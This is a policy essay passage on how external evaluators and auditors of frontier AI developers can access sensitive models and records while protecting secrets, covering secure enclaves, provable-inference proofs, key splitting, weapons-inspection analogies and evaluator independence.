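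Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can give. They call level 1 the peak of current practice. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors would see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so audits today cannot rule it out.

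Brundage and colleagues suggest having a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise them. A summary protects the details, but the system might omit an important paragraph, so auditors could first test the system on documents they have already read.

### Hiding the test from the developer

Evaluators have secrets as well. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that most work on access has neglected these secrets. A privacy problem arises when the evaluator needs information that the model's owner wants to hide. It is mutual when the owner also needs information that the evaluator wants to hide.

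For example, an evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, which the owner wants to restrict because it would help anyone with a harmful request. The owner may want to read the evaluator's prompts to check that nobody is misusing it. But the evaluator wants to hide the prompts, since the owner could train on them and some may contain dangerous information.

Bucknall and colleagues describe a case involving ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles for testing AI systems. Its creators tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set rather than the fully private one, because the questions had to pass through OpenAI's servers. Evaluators may also want to hide how they score answers, since a developer that knows the scoring method can build a model to satisfy it.

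Some of these conflicts have simple solutions. An evaluator needs to know whether two tests used the same version of a model, but a version's name might reveal something about its design. The developer could instead give each version an arbitrary label, such as 7041, that only identifies it. But a dishonest developer could put the same label on two different models, submitting a cautious one for testing and selling the other.

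The zero retention that several developers promise weakens the exposure premise for test questions, but the evaluator usually cannot verify the deletion.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave could protect both sides without relying on such promises. It is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates, so that even the machine's owner cannot read what is inside. A test might work like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator inspect the test program and agree on what it may output.
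2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs a short fingerprint of it. This step, called attestation, shows that the program is the one they approved.
3. Each side checks the fingerprint, then sends the key that decrypts its own contribution: the model's weights or the test questions.
4. The program runs the test, releases the score and erases everything else.

If the system works, neither side gets a copy of the other's secrets. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 can carry at most about 6.7 bits of information. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter takes up 8 trillion bits, so even a million scores could reveal only a tiny fraction of its weights. A few bits can still reveal a small secret, such as which of two training methods the developer used, so both sides have to read the program carefully.

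Restricting the output also limits what the evaluator can learn, since nobody can check the grading without transcripts. The program could release the transcripts to the evaluator alone, but then someone outside the developer would hold its model's most dangerous answers.

Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip could expose both the weights and the questions. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties have to be online at once, and that privacy-preserving tools of this kind probably need to become more efficient before evaluators can use them reliably on very large computations. Attestation identifies the program, but it cannot establish that the developer supplied the weights of the model it sells.

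### Proving which model answered

Cryptographic proofs can help with that last problem. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced a given response. To commit, the company publishes a short fingerprint calculated from the model's weights. Outsiders cannot recover the weights from the fingerprint, and the company cannot find a different model that matches it. For each response, the company then generates a zkSNARK, a type of proof that anyone can check without seeing the weights.

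A test on a committed model could establish more than a test on a model identified only by a label, such as 7041. If the company later gave its customers proofs for the same fingerprint, the customers would know that they were using the model the evaluator had tested.

The main obstacle is the extra computing that proofs require. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which use only part of their weights for each token. A test that normally takes 100 hours of computing would need about 7,000 to 9,500 hours if the developer proved every answer.

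An evaluator could reduce the computation needed by checking a sample. Suppose a test has 10,000 answers. The company hands over all of them before the evaluator chooses 100 at random and asks for proofs. At FlashProve's overhead, this would add roughly 70–95% to the computation the test requires. If the company had secretly used another model for 3% of the answers, the chance that all 100 checks would miss it is 0.97¹⁰⁰, about 5%.

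These proofs weaken the usefulness premise, because someone who stole one would learn nothing about the weights. But they establish only where an answer came from. A dangerous model can produce valid proofs, and the company may have a more capable model that it has never committed to. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. A regulator would still need another way to find undeclared training runs.

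### Keys, logs and release reviews

Ordinary security practices can reduce the danger from records that evaluators have to keep. METR explains in an account of its practices that it assigns information to six levels of confidentiality and puts the level in the names of documents and Slack channels. Staff need a physical security key or similar device to log in, and most services accept only computers that METR has approved. New employees practise answering awkward questions about confidential work. These rules help only where they apply, and METR lost its API key through a researcher's personal server (METR, 2026).

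An evaluator can encrypt each developer's records with a different key, so that a stolen key opens only one developer's records. It can also split each key with the developer, so that opening the records requires both parts. If each part has an independent 5% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that a thief gets both is 0.25%. But the developer could then block an investigation by withholding its part. To prevent this, the evaluator can give a third part to someone else, such as a court, and require any two of the three, so that no single holder can open the records or block access to them. The chance that at least two parts are stolen is then about 0.7%.

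Access logs do not prevent theft, but they reduce uncertainty about what was taken, as Bugzilla's logs did for Mozilla. Deleting dangerous material sooner leaves less to steal, but it also leaves investigators with less to examine.

None of this prevents someone from piecing together sensitive information from separate releases. METR's rules for staff address small versions of this problem. Employees may point out that a company's published policy lacks some component, but should avoid remarks such as "no lab currently has anything close to being able to do this task". A listener could learn something about unreleased models from even a casual remark like this by someone who tests them. METR also warns employees against forecasting on public prediction markets about matters they may have inside knowledge of.

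For a longer document, a reviewer can list the new facts in it and look for public information that would make each one more revealing. This tests the added value premise before publication, while a fact can still be removed. The work grows quickly with the number of public documents. If 200 relevant documents are already public, one more creates 200 new pairs and 19,900 new groups of three. Software can search many of these combinations, but no reviewer can know what another organisation will publish later.

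### How weapons inspectors keep secrets

International weapons inspectors have faced the same conflict for decades. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. The inspected country may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and limit sample analysis to checking whether chemicals listed in the treaty are present. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that bind them until five years after they leave the job.

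The treaty also requires a country that gives less than full access to make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol similarly lets countries protect commercial secrets, but not by blocking the work inspectors must do to give credible assurance that a site has no undeclared nuclear material. An AI developer's right to redact could come with a similar duty. If Anthropic removed an estimate of algorithmic progress, for instance, it would have to offer other evidence for the conclusion that depended on the estimate.

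Limiting a test's result to "present" or "absent" is much like letting an enclave release only a score. This limit works well for chemical weapons inspections because the treaty specifies which chemicals matter. AI evaluators often do not know in advance what they are looking for, so they lose more than weapons inspectors do when a company narrows the questions they may ask.

### A request for the whole file

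Suppose a parliamentary committee asks an invented developer called Heron for its full evaluation file on a model called Rowan. Heron has embedded evaluators, and a biosecurity group has tested Rowan in an enclave that released the transcripts only to the group. Heron could divide the file like this:

| Part of the file | Who sees it in full | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and test conditions | Everyone | All of it |
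| Biology questions and Rowan's answers | The biosecurity group | The score and one sample question with the dangerous details blacked out |
| An unrepaired way around the safeguards | Heron's security staff and two embedded evaluators | A statement that it exists, and a general description after the repair |
| Computing power used in training | The embedded evaluators, and committee members in a reading room | A marked redaction, with the evaluators' opinion of it |
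| Minutes of the decision to release Rowan | The embedded evaluators, and committee members in a reading room | The evaluators' summary |
| Rowan's weights | Authorised staff at Heron | A fingerprint, with proofs for a sample of answers |

In a reading room, committee members can read the minutes and find out whether managers overruled the safety team. They receive no copy of the confidential parts, so a break-in at parliament would expose only their notes. Anthropic could offer the same arrangement to Liam Byrne's committee, which asked for a confidential copy of METR's assessment.

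Heron cannot see which biology questions Rowan answered dangerously. If the biosecurity group wants Heron to fix the problem, it has to describe it without revealing the questions. The committee cannot tell whether the group graded the answers correctly, though it could ask a second group of biologists to regrade a random sample.

Nobody outside Heron can be certain that the file is complete either. The embedded evaluators could compare it with Heron's records of computer use and look for test runs that have no result in the file. If they found 60 runs and only 52 results, they would know to ask about the other eight. But they would miss a run on a computer that Heron had never mentioned.

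### Trusting the evaluator

Cotra raises the main objection to private access, which is that the public has to trust an evaluator's judgement. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that this trust would be deserved, arguing that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic could not revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an accountant who had lived with or dated someone under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

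METR's November assessment partly answers this criticism, because an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to draw attention to the redactions. But one critical report doesn't show what METR would do if the next one put its access at risk.

Publishing all the evidence that is safe to release would reduce how much the public has to take on trust. More evaluators would also help. If two evaluators each have a 30% chance of missing a serious problem, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 9%. But the second evaluator may add very little if both rely on the same interviews and incomplete files.

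Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit to oversee the auditors, using government-approved standards, and to be able to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that people wait before changing jobs between auditors and AI companies, and that standard contracts prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. These measures would address Gyges's point about independence without making any sensitive record public.

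These measures would do less to give evaluators authority. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. A company can end voluntary access whenever it chooses, and when Anthropic declined to submit a model in September, the British institute could not compel it to, as Ruberry reported. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to its October update. Such a pledge is easier to abandon than a legal duty. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence.
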